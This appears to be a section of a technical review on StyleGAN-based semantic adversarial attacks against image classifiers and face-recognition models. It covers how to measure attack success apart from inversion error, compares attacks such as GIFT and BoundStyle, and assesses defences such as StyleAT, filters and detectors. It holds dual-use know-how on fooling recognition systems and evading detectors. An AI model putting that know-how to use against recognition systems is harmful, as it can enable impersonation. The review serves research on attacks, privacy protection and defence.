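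A hypothetical experiment illustrates the effect on success rates. It runs the same attack on 1,000 photographs that a classifier labels correctly, once after each of two inversion methods.

| | Inverter A | Inverter B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs classified correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reconstructions classified correctly | 940 | 700 |
| Errors after the attack | 500 | 650 |
| Raw success rate | 50% | 65% |
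| Success among images that survived inversion | 440/940 = 47% | 350/700 = 50% |
| Errors that the attack added | 440 | 350 |

The attack's raw success rate is 15 points higher with inverter B than with inverter A. But inversion alone caused 300 of B's 650 errors and only 60 of A's 500. Among images that the classifier still got right after inversion, the gap shrinks to three points, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The attack also added more errors with A than with B, because more images were still classified correctly after inversion with A.

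These corrected rates assume that every image the classifier got wrong after inversion stayed wrong after the edit. An edit can also correct an error. If that happened to a third of the initial errors, the 500 final errors for A would include 40 old ones and 460 new ones, a rate of 49%. For B, there would be 200 old errors and 450 new ones, a rate of 64%, and the gap would again be 15 points. The totals don't show which case applies, so a researcher has to record whether the classifier was right about each photograph before inversion, after inversion and after the attack.

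Even the corrected rates compare different sets of images. Inverter B removed 300 photographs, probably the ones closest to the classifier's decision boundary. The remaining copies may therefore be harder to attack, or they may be easier to attack because B also weakened the classifier's confidence in them. Counting only photographs that remain after both inversions removes the difference in selection. Comparing the classifier's margins on the two sets of copies would show whether B lowered its confidence.

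### How classifiers respond to unedited copies

*Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the most direct evidence of how much inversion alone matters. Chai and colleagues tried to make classifiers more accurate by inverting each test photograph, generating slight variations of it and averaging the classifier's predictions. To see why this often helped so little, they also ran classifiers on reconstructions.

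The largest drop they measured was on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. They used a StyleGAN2 that takes the class as an additional input, started each search from the average code for the picture's predicted class, and optimized for 200 steps. A ResNet-18 classifier was right on 95.04% of the real test pictures and 84.68% of the reconstructions. At least 10.9% of the pictures it had classified correctly must therefore have become errors, so an attack that inverted these pictures and made no other change would already have a success rate of about 11%.

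Such errors can arise in two ways. The reconstruction may no longer show the object, in which case the classifier's new answer is not really a mistake, or the object may be recognizable but have flaws that were absent from the classifier's training data. Chai and colleagues tried to reduce the second problem by training classifiers further on reconstructions. For cars, this raised accuracy from 96.9% to 97.9% when the classifier also averaged its predictions over generated views. On CIFAR-10, the retrained classifier was still less accurate than the original was on real images, and they suspect that many reconstructions no longer showed the original class.

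The effect of inversion error also depends on how fine the classes are. For cars, the researchers used only three broad types because the copies did not preserve make and model. They found that inversion substantially hurt classification on ImageNet, but they give no figure.

Results were much better on faces. Chai and colleagues trained a classifier to detect smiles, then tested it on copies made by an encoder and refined with different amounts of optimization.

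| Image | LPIPS from the photograph | Smile classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 0 | 93.6% |
| Encoder only | 0.443 | 92.2% |
| 50 steps | 0.252 | 93.2% |
| 250 steps | 0.179 | 93.6% |
| 500 steps | 0.152 | 93.4% |

Even on the roughest copies, the classifier's accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points lower than on photographs. After 250 steps it was as accurate as on photographs, although the copies were still clearly different from them. A smile is a large feature that StyleGAN learned from thousands of faces, so it survives when finer details do not. The same LPIPS distance can matter a lot for one task and hardly at all for another, so LPIPS can't replace a reconstruction-only control.

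Many answers can also change even when accuracy drops only slightly. The test set held 2,824 photographs, so the 1.4-point drop corresponds to about 40 more errors. Those could come from 40 answers going from right to wrong, or from 200 doing so while 160 went from wrong to right. An attack's success rate includes only the answers that became wrong, so the second case would add 200 apparent successes.

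A better generator may also preserve more of the content on CIFAR-10. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) used the newer StyleGAN-XL to recover clean pictures from attacked ones. Its searches in W+ usually ended at a picture of the correct class, whichever class they started from, though the reported classification results cover only 100 test pictures. The starting point can also make a difference. In *Invert and Defend* (2019), which used GANs other than StyleGAN, searches that started from an encoder's estimate produced copies whose content matched the source better than those from direct optimization. The evidence is a set of example pictures from CIFAR-10 and the face collection CelebA.

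### Random edits as a substitute control

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, compared their attack with random attribute changes. They attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female, using two networks that change attributes such as glasses or age. Neither network was a StyleGAN, but both encode and decode the photograph, which introduces its own reconstruction error. For each of 500 photographs, the researchers also tried ten random attribute settings and kept the one that was worst for the classifier.

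When Fader Networks, one of the two editing systems, could change only one attribute, the classifier's accuracy was 89% to 96% under random settings and 14% to 52% under the optimized attack. If reconstruction alone caused many errors, they should have appeared under random settings too. In one test, the classifier was still correct on 96% of faces under the worst of ten random edits, so reconstruction probably caused errors on no more than about 4% of faces there. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the classifier is generally insensitive to reconstruction error.

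Their results for AttGAN, the other system, don't support that conclusion. With five attributes, random settings reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while the optimized attack reduced it only to 70.4%. With six, accuracy was 40.4% under random settings and 39.4% under the optimized attack. The random edits may have been large enough to fool the classifier, or the reconstructions may have been poor. Only testing the classifier on unedited reconstructions could distinguish these explanations. Random edits are a useful addition to that test because they show how much an attack gains from following the target model's gradients.

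### Making the copies the dataset

A researcher can avoid inversion error by treating the reconstructions as the source images. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, trained a StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. They inverted 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs by minimizing LPIPS plus the absolute pixel error. Their dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, consists of the reconstructions, their latent codes and the labels of the original photographs.

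Every image in this dataset has an exact code, so x and x_rec are the same picture. Lin and colleagues chose this design because the difference between real and generated images is hard to quantify and can make results inconclusive. Their attack on the latent code, which changes each coordinate by at most 0.02, reduced a normally trained classifier's accuracy from 74.72% to 0.26%, and the edit must have caused the entire drop.

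The design provides no direct evidence of how well the latent attack works on photographs. Lin and colleagues tested pixel attacks and other distortions on the natural photographs, but they could not test the latent attack there because a photograph has no exact latent code. The same classifier, trained on copies, was right on only 67.21% of the natural test photographs, about 7.5 points fewer than on their copies. The two kinds of picture therefore differ enough to affect the classifier's accuracy, and an attack's success rate on one need not hold for the other.

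Another weakness is that each copy keeps its photograph's label even if the animal or vehicle has become unrecognizable. Some of the 25% of copies that the classifier got wrong before the attack may therefore no longer show their labelled class. The paper also has no human labels for the attacked images. When Christensen and colleagues later ran Lin and colleagues' code attack with a different generator and photographs, people could rarely name the object. On-Manifold ImageNet therefore shows clearly that changing a code can change a classifier's answer, but it is much weaker evidence that people would call the new answer wrong.

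### When the encoder has already met a face-recognition model

Inversion error may also differ between recognition models. The pSp encoder's training rewards copies that ArcFace matches to their original photographs, but a model that relies more on skin texture or hairline shape may give the same copies much lower match scores.

A test against ArcFace would then make the inversion look better than it is. A test against an unfamiliar model would include more inversion errors, which the researchers might mistake for successful transfer. Suppose the edit alone fools the surrogate model on 30% of faces and an unfamiliar model on 15%, or half as often. If inversion causes errors on another 5% of faces for the surrogate and another 20% for the unfamiliar model, the measured success rate is 35% on both, and the edit appears to transfer fully.

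The size of this effect in practice is unknown. The face attacks described so far were published without scores showing how well unedited copies match their own identities across several recognition models. Tuning the generator without an identity loss avoids favoring any recognition model, which may make transfer results easier to interpret.

### One attack in W, W+ and F

*Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection*, which introduced GIFT, compares the same attack in three latent spaces. GIFT is designed to make a face pass as a chosen person on models the attacker can't access. It uses StyleGAN2 and the encoder that Kang, Kim and Cho developed for F, then refines the encoder's code for 1,200 steps by minimizing the squared pixel error plus ten times LPIPS.

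The attack itself takes 50 steps and minimizes

L = L_adv + 0.01 · L_sem

L_adv is the cosine distance between the edited face and a photograph x_t of the chosen person, averaged over several surrogate models. Before each comparison, GIFT may resize the edited face or add noise, so that the edit does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. L_sem compares maps that divide the source and edited faces into regions such as hair, nose and mouth. This keeps the features in place, but it can't guarantee that viewers still recognize the person in the source image, because two different people can have very similar maps. The evidence that viewers do recognize the person consists of example pictures.

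Unlike CLIP2Protect, GIFT can change the whole latent code. Doing so transferred better in tests by GIFT's developers. Some of this advantage may come from changing the face more, as happened when Shamshad and colleagues let every layer change.

Against the usual four recognition models, GIFT impersonated the chosen person in 89.7% of cases on average, compared with 64.9% for CLIP2Protect. Its lowest rate was 63.5%, against FaceNet on CelebA-HQ. The developers give no rate for unedited reconstructions, but inversion probably explains as little of GIFT's success as it did of CLIP2Protect's.

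GIFT's lead may be smaller than its developers report. In their identification test, the chosen person ranked first for 57.1% of edited faces, but Wang and colleagues later reported 24.7% in the same kind of test. Their figures for TIP-IM and CLIP2Protect match the earlier ones almost exactly, so they probably copied those results and ran GIFT again. Neither paper explains the difference in GIFT's results, which may reflect different settings, photographs or chosen people.

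To compare latent spaces, the developers computed edits on one recognition model and tested them on the other three, with a false match rate of 1%. The FID values below are averages over the four choices of model.

| Space | FID of the attacked faces | Transfer, as the developers describe it |
|---|---|---|
| W | 42.14 | strongest |
| W+ | 39.97 | weakest |
| F | 31.26 | strong |

The developers prefer F because it combines the best FID with high transfer. Their FID values are slightly better for W+ than for W, although their introduction states that W+ gives lower image quality. The transfer results appear only in charts, without exact figures.

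A closer copy did not consistently help or hurt the attack. W transferred best even though it usually gives the roughest copies, and F, which gives the closest copies, also transferred well. Every change an attacker can make in W is also possible in W+, by changing all the layers' vectors together. The weaker result for W+ may therefore come from starting codes that are harder to edit, or from layer-by-layer changes that suit only the surrogate model. The second explanation fits F less well, because F offers even more freedom but still transferred well.

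The comparison does not control for the size of the edits. GIFT's optimizer moves each coordinate by roughly 0.002 per step, or up to about 0.1 over 50 steps. In W, this changes 512 numbers that act on every layer, while in F, with a 16 × 16 feature map, it can change more than 130,000 numbers, many of which affect only one part of the picture. The developers do not report how far the images moved from their reconstructions in each space. A feature map of that size could also carry noise-like patterns, and the developers describe their aim as integrating "adversarial noises" with the features of the face. They did not test how much of the effect would remain after blurring or compression.

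The FID values may mostly measure reconstruction quality. They barely depend on which recognition model GIFT attacked, ranging from 39.91 to 40.05 in W+ and from 31.12 to 31.42 in F. If the edits caused most of the damage, FID would probably vary more between attacked models. The FID of unedited reconstructions in each space would settle the question.

### Encoder, optimization, tuning or feature map

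The next table compares the main kinds of inversion. C marks results from a controlled comparison, in which one group of researchers ran the competing methods under the same conditions. P marks results that come from different papers and so can't be ranked directly.

| Inversion | Error of the copy | Room to edit | Attack outcome | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (e4e) | LPIPS 0.20, identity similarity 0.50 (C) | people preferred its edited faces to a plain W+ encoder's (C) | StyleAdv hid the identity in 93–96% of cases on MS-Celeb-1M (P) | 0.11 s (C) |
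| Optimization in W+ | LPIPS 0.09, identity similarity 0.78 (C) | head turned 11° by an edit that gives 15° in W (C) | weaker transfer than W or F in GIFT's tests (C) | 228 s (C) |
| Generator tuning (PTI) | LPIPS 0.09, identity similarity 0.85 (C) | head turned almost 15° by the same edit (C) | CLIP2Protect impersonated the chosen person in 65% of cases (P) | 56 s (C) |
| Feature map (F) | LPIPS 0.02 with StyleFeatureEditor (P) | edits failed without a separately trained editor (C) | better FID than W or W+ and strong transfer in GIFT's tests (C), 90% impersonation (P) | 0.07 s with StyleFeatureEditor (P), 1,200 steps for GIFT (P) |

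Researchers have measured copying error and editability under controlled conditions far more often than attack strength. The only controlled attack results in the table compare latent spaces. None of these studies ran the same attack after each of encoder, optimization, tuning and feature-map inversion. The APT ablation that froze the generator's weights comes close to this comparison, but freezing them both removed the tuning and changed the attack.

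The feature map may not explain all of the difference between the 65% and 90% impersonation results, although both come from the same kind of test. CLIP2Protect could change only some of the layers, and its edits also had to match a makeup prompt. Running GIFT's loss on a tuned generator would show how much the feature map contributes.

Flaws in an inverted image can help hide a person's identity but seldom help impersonate someone else. StyleAdv's 93–96% success rate therefore can't show that encoders give stronger attacks than tuning, because CLIP2Protect, which used tuning, had to achieve impersonation, the harder goal.

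Of the four approaches, tuning has the best evidence for combining a close copy with a code that is easy to edit, so it is a reasonable choice for an attacker who has only a few photographs and plenty of time. Feature maps copy even more closely but are harder to edit. GIFT avoids this problem by optimizing the F code for each photograph, but this takes many more steps than a single pass through an encoder.

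Computing time also limits the evidence researchers can collect. At the speeds Alaluf and colleagues measured, inverting 1,000 photographs would take about two minutes with e4e, 15 hours with PTI and 63 hours with the W+ search. Chai and colleagues limited their optimization to 500 steps, or 30 to 45 seconds per picture, so that they could process whole datasets. Slow inversion tends to keep test sets small, and in a small test set a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

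### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation needs the following measurements to separate the attack from the inversion:

1. The target model's answer on the photograph, the unedited reconstruction and the attacked image, recorded for each photograph. For face recognition, this means match scores against a different photograph of the same person, as well as decisions at a stated threshold.
2. The raw success rate, and the rate among images that survived inversion. Researchers who discard failed inversions, as Na and colleagues did for Latent-HSJA, should report how many they discarded.
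3. The distances from photograph to reconstruction, from reconstruction to attacked image, and from photograph to attacked image. At least one of the measures should play no part in the inversion or the attack, such as a recognition model that neither of them used.
4. Results for random edits that change the reconstruction by as much as the attack does.
5. For attacks that tune the generator, results for a copy tuned for the same number of steps without the fooling term.
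6. Human judgements of both the reconstruction and the attacked image. If people already fail to recognize the reconstruction, the edit is not to blame.
7. The time for inversion and attack together, on the same hardware for every method.

Most of these controls add little work. Every attack reconstructs the photograph before editing it, so the most important control requires only one more run of the target model per photograph, on the unedited reconstruction. Collecting human judgements takes the most work, but researchers who already ask people about the attacked images can include the reconstructions in the same study.

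## Defences and their measured effect

A defender can train the target model on edited images, filter each incoming image, or try to detect and reject edited ones. Researchers designed most filters and detectors to counter pixel noise and have seldom tested them on StyleGAN edits. Training on edited images has the strongest evidence, but it helps less when the attacker knows about the defence.

### Training on generated edits

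Adversarial training adds attacked images to a model's training data and labels them with the correct class. In 2021, Poursaeed and colleagues did this with their own style and noise attacks and called it generative adversarial training. Half of the training images were clean and half were attacked. The attack changed a few neighbouring layers at a time, so some images had a new viewpoint and others only new colours. The researchers kept only attacked images that fooled the classifier within ten steps, to exclude unrealistic ones.

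The table gives accuracy before and after this training, except for object detection, where it gives average precision.

| Task | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | 88.9% → 89.5% | 0.0% → 78.4% |
| Male or female, CelebA-HQ | 95.7% → 96.2% | 0.0% → 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 76.4% |
| Labelling every pixel of a scene | 67.9% → 69.1% | 2.7% → 60.2% |
| Object detection | 39.0% → 40.2% | 2.0% → 33.7% |

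Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Training on PGD noise, for example, lowered it to 81.2% on LSUN. Poursaeed and colleagues instead report small gains in clean accuracy, which they attribute to the realism of their generated images. Realism seems to matter, since training on images from an earlier generator-based attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three datasets. But extra StyleGAN images might have raised accuracy even without adversarial edits. Training a classifier on unedited StyleGAN images would have tested this.

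The retrained classifiers' accuracy under attack is harder to interpret. The attack normally runs until the classifier errs, so their scores must depend either on a limit on the number of steps or on reusing images made for the original classifier. The paper doesn't specify which applies to classification.

Training on StyleGAN edits also helped against other attacks. The retrained LSUN classifier was right on 39.4% of images under PGD, 47.8% under spatial distortion and 52.3% under recolouring. However, a classifier trained on PGD noise was right on only 6.3% of StyleGAN edits.

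Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training was the closest competitor to generative adversarial training. Its published average accuracy on unseen attacks is 36.5%, compared with 42.1% for the generative method, but these averages cover different attacks. On the three attacks that neither method trained on, the perceptual method averages 43.0% and the generative method 46.5%. The difference in clean accuracy is larger, with 72.4% for the perceptual method and 89.5% for the generative one.

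All the StyleGAN training images came from random codes, so these results don't show how a retrained classifier handles edited photographs. Fine-tuning on APT images, which started from photographs, raised accuracy under attack by only 2.5 points.

### How StyleAT trains a face-recognition model

Shapira and colleagues published StyleAT in September 2026 and describe it as the first defence designed for general semantic attacks on face recognition. It fine-tunes an existing recognition model on pairs of photographs of the same person, using three losses:

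L = λ_clean · L_clean + λ_edit · L_edit + λ_noise · L_noise

L_clean uses the original photographs and preserves ordinary accuracy. L_edit uses faces that BoundStyle has edited, and L_noise uses the same edited faces with added pixel noise. Their weights, which add up to 1, are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2 for ResNet and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for RepVGG.

Each loss is a triplet loss, which compares a face a with another photograph p of the same person and a photograph n of someone else:

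max( 0, sim(n, a) − sim(p, a) + μ )

The loss is zero when a is more similar to p than to n by at least the margin μ. For L_edit and L_noise, the attack changes a. StyleAT then sets n to the hard negative, the face of a different person in the current batch that most resembles the attacked face.

Suppose that μ is 0.1, and that before the attack a face scores 0.60 with its own pair and 0.30 with the nearest stranger. The loss is zero, so this triplet doesn't change the model. After the attack, the scores are 0.35 and 0.40, and the loss is 0.15. Training then moves the edited face closer to its pair and further from that stranger. A stranger picked at random might have scored only 0.10, and the loss would again be zero.

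During training, BoundStyle takes three steps at β = 3 instead of the 30 used in testing. The noise attack takes two PGD steps and may change each colour value by up to 24 out of 255, three times the common limit.

The short attacks make training practical. Eight passes over 52,269 pairs require about 418,000 edited faces. At the speeds Shapira and colleagues measured, generating these faces would take about 40 GPU-days with full BoundStyle attacks and about 380 with DiffPrivate, but roughly four with three-step attacks. Each training run took about four days on eight RTX A5000 graphics cards, or 32 GPU-days, for each recognition model, and the researchers needed several runs to choose the loss weights. Inverting the training photographs took another 4.7 GPU-days and tuning the generator 4.3, but each was done only once for all the runs.

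### What StyleAT gained

In the white-box test, the attacker computes edits directly on the retrained model. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs that each model still accepted, without and with StyleAT.

| Attack and budget | ResNet, LFW | RepVGG, LFW | ResNet, VGG-Face | RepVGG, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1 → 99.5 | 99.1 → 99.5 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 |
| BoundStyle, β = 1 | 93.5 → 97.7 | 92.6 → 97.2 | 84.0 → 88.5 | 80.8 → 89.1 |
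| BoundStyle, β = 1.5 | 83.8 → 91.7 | 83.3 → 92.1 | 72.4 → 81.4 | 71.2 → 80.8 |
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 70.8 → 84.3 | 69.4 → 84.7 | 59.6 → 65.4 | 60.3 → 69.9 |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 39.5 → 50.7 | 40.5 → 54.3 | 34.6 → 35.3 | 32.0 → 35.7 |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8 → 86.6 | 72.7 → 92.6 | 30.3 → 41.9 | 32.3 → 43.2 |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 41.7 → 54.2 | 43.5 → 64.4 | 22.6 → 27.7 | 22.6 → 31.0 |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8 → 47.2 | 38.0 → 50.0 | 17.4 → 18.1 | 17.4 → 20.6 |

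The largest gain against BoundStyle is 15.3 points, for RepVGG on LFW at β = 2. The paper's introduction reports gains of up to 28.6 points and a later passage up to 33.3, but no white-box result is close to either figure. The 33.3 comes from the easier gray-box test, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

StyleAT helped much less on VGG-Face than on LFW. On VGG-Face, ResNet gained 0.7 points at β = 3, which is about one pair out of 156, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without StyleAT overlap at every budget. On LFW, ResNet gained 11.2 points at β = 3, about 2.4 times the standard error, so that gain is probably real. The whole evaluation uses 372 pairs.

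The results at small budgets matter more in practice, because at β = 3 only a third of viewers still recognized the person. At β = 1, StyleAT removed more than 60% of each model's errors on LFW. On VGG-Face, it removed 28% of ResNet's errors and 43% of RepVGG's. Some of this gain may come from tolerating inversion error, because StyleAT trains on StyleGAN images and a model could learn to tolerate the generator's usual flaws as well as the edits. Testing each model with and without StyleAT on unedited reconstructions would separate the two effects.

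Training at β = 3 also trains the model to match faces that most people would say don't match, which could make it accept strangers too often. Shapira and colleagues set the match threshold so that 1% of unedited LFW pairs of different people pass, which rules out a general rise in false matches. But they attacked only pairs of the same person, so their results don't show whether StyleAT makes impersonation easier or harder.

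StyleAT also has no robustness certificate, so a stronger attack could still defeat the retrained models. The researchers suggest randomized smoothing in the latent space for future work. Their tests cover only digital edits, not makeup or accessories worn in front of a camera.

### The unseen diffusion attack

StyleAT never trains on DiffPrivate but still improves accuracy against it, so training against style edits seems to help against other kinds of edit too. Much of the gain, however, comes from the noise loss. At DiffPrivate budgets of 4, 5 and 6, StyleAT improved ResNet's accuracy on LFW by 14.8, 12.5 and 13.4 points. Without the noise loss, the gains were only 7.8, 4.6 and 4.2 points.

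Results for an older defence also suggest that resistance to pixel changes helps against DiffPrivate but not against style edits. Defence against occlusion attacks (DOA) trains a model on faces partly covered by adversarial patches, without any latent edits. Against DiffPrivate at the same three budgets, it gave ResNet 85.6%, 54.6% and 42.6% accuracy, close to StyleAT at the first two. Against BoundStyle at β = 3, DOA lowered ResNet's accuracy from 39.5% to 35.4%.

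In the gray-box test, with DiffPrivate at a budget of 6, StyleAT raised RepVGG's accuracy on LFW from 38.0% to 88.9%. But when the attacker used the retrained model's own gradients, accuracy was 50.0%.

Hardening accounts for only part of that 51-point gain. Based on DiffPrivate's transfer score, an ordinary model that the attack was not optimised against would still accept about 72% of the LFW pairs at this budget. Switching to a different recognition model might therefore have achieved much of the improvement.

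### Why filters miss style edits

JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters barely weakened BoundStyle, and the arithmetic of a blur shows why. A blur of width σ multiplies a pattern that repeats r times across an image N pixels wide by

exp( −2π² σ² r² / N² )

For a 112-pixel face and a one-pixel blur, this factor is 0.08 at r = 40, so the blur removes most of a fine noise pattern. The factor is 0.70 at r = 15, the radius that contains most of BoundStyle's changes, and 0.96 at r = 5. The blur preserves a wider jaw or a new direction of light for the same reason it preserves the face, and a filter strong enough to remove the edit would also remove the features needed for recognition.

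The best filter gained 6 points against BoundStyle, but this was in gray-box tests, which favour the filters because an attacker who knows about a filter can include it in the optimization.

DiffPure works differently. Before its diffusion model cleans the image, it mixes in random noise,

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where ε is the noise and a smaller ᾱ means more of it. The method treats an adversarial perturbation as one more kind of noise, as *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* explains. The added noise drowns out the perturbation, and the diffusion model restores a natural-looking image without it.

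A BoundStyle image already shows a natural-looking face, so the diffusion model is unlikely to undo the edit. But it must redraw the details that the added noise covered, and may get some of the person's features slightly wrong. This would explain why DiffPure lowered accuracy against BoundStyle instead of raising it. If so, DiffPure should also lower match scores for unedited photographs. Shapira and colleagues instead propose that purification works when an attack's structure fits the way diffusion models operate, as DiffPrivate's does. Their results fit both explanations.

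DiffPure's large gain against DiffPrivate also depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have broken diffusion-based defences by computing gradients through the whole denoising process, one segment at a time to save memory.

### Detectors that use inversion

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, used StyleGAN2 to detect attacks. Their detector inverts the incoming image, moves the code slightly along a harmless direction such as a smile, and generates many copies x_1, …, x_V. It then computes how often the classifier F gives a copy the same label as the original input:

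consistency = (number of copies with F(x_i) = F(x)) / V

A clean photograph should keep its label when an edit makes the person smile a little more, so the detector rejects images whose labels have low consistency across such edits. It sets the rejection threshold using only clean images.

Nearly all copies of clean images kept their label, but under 20% of copies of attacked images did. On faces, the detector caught 92% of images altered by C&W, a strong pixel attack, while accepting 99.3% of clean images. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, it caught just over 80% of attacked faces and wrongly rejected up to 20% of clean ones. The reported time of 0.12 seconds per face apparently covers only generating the copies, not the 700 optimization steps that refine each code.

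All the attacks in these tests were pixel noise. The detector works partly because StyleGAN can't reproduce most noise patterns, so the copies lose the attack and get a different label. Some copies even returned to the correct label. A style edit doesn't have this weakness, because StyleGAN can reproduce the edited face, and copies with slightly different smiles would probably keep the wrong label too. The detector might catch edits that only just cross the decision boundary, but Wang and colleagues did not test any.

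The 2023 paper *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* uses inversion to identify the type of attack as well as the correct class. It models an attacked image x′ as a clean generated picture plus a perturbation,

x′ ≈ G(z) + D · a

where D is a collection of perturbations computed on training images and a selects a few of them. The algorithm alternates between improving the code z and improving a. On 100 CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with three kinds of bounded pixel noise, the classifier was right on 78% of the recovered pictures, up from 0%. The method named the kind of noise correctly in 56% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

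A StyleGAN edit would defeat this method because the attacked image is itself a generator output, G(c + δ). The generator can therefore reproduce the whole image with D · a at zero, and the algorithm would treat the edited face as clean.

### Why detection does not settle identity

A deepfake detector checks an image for signs that software generated or altered it, and might catch edits that these two methods miss. But detecting that a picture is synthetic doesn't help a face-recognition system identify the person in it. An operator who rejects every flagged picture would also turn away the many people who use beauty filters. If 1,500 of 10,000 uploads use a beauty filter and another ten are attacks, even a perfect detector of edited images would flag 1,510 pictures, of which fewer than 1% are attacks.

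The effect of rejecting a picture depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to open an account with another person's face fails if the system rejects the picture, but someone trying to avoid identification succeeds unless the operator can still work out who they are. Shapira and colleagues therefore present detection as an additional layer of defence. They add that detectors often perform poorly on images from unfamiliar generators, and that attackers with access to a detector can evade it.

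### The same edits as privacy protection

Many researchers who develop these edits want to protect people from unwanted face recognition. Le and Carlsson present StyleAdv as a privacy tool, and Shamshad and colleagues describe the goal as preventing face recognition from matching one person's photographs across social media sites. People who use the edits this way want the match to fail, so a defence like StyleAT threatens their privacy.

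StyleAT's gray-box results are the relevant ones for privacy protection because someone protecting a photograph must compute the edit on whatever models are available and can't know how a company will train its next one. The photograph may stay online for years, and the company can retrain its model and search old pictures again. When DiffPrivate edited LFW faces at its largest tested budget, the StyleAT version of RepVGG still matched 88.9% of them to their owners. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this shows a limitation of generative edits as privacy protection.

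A stronger edit might still work, but it would make the person harder for friends to recognize. Only 47% of viewers recognized people at that DiffPrivate budget, so in this test the edit hid people better from human viewers than from the hardened model.

Le and Carlsson say that combining DiffPrivate's two modes protects identity even against DiffPure. DiffPure filters the image, so their claim doesn't cover a retrained recognition model. Shapira and colleagues tested StyleAT only against BoundStyle and a capped version of DiffPrivate, so it is not known how much protection StyleAdv, CLIP2Protect or the uncapped DiffPrivate would still provide against a hardened model.
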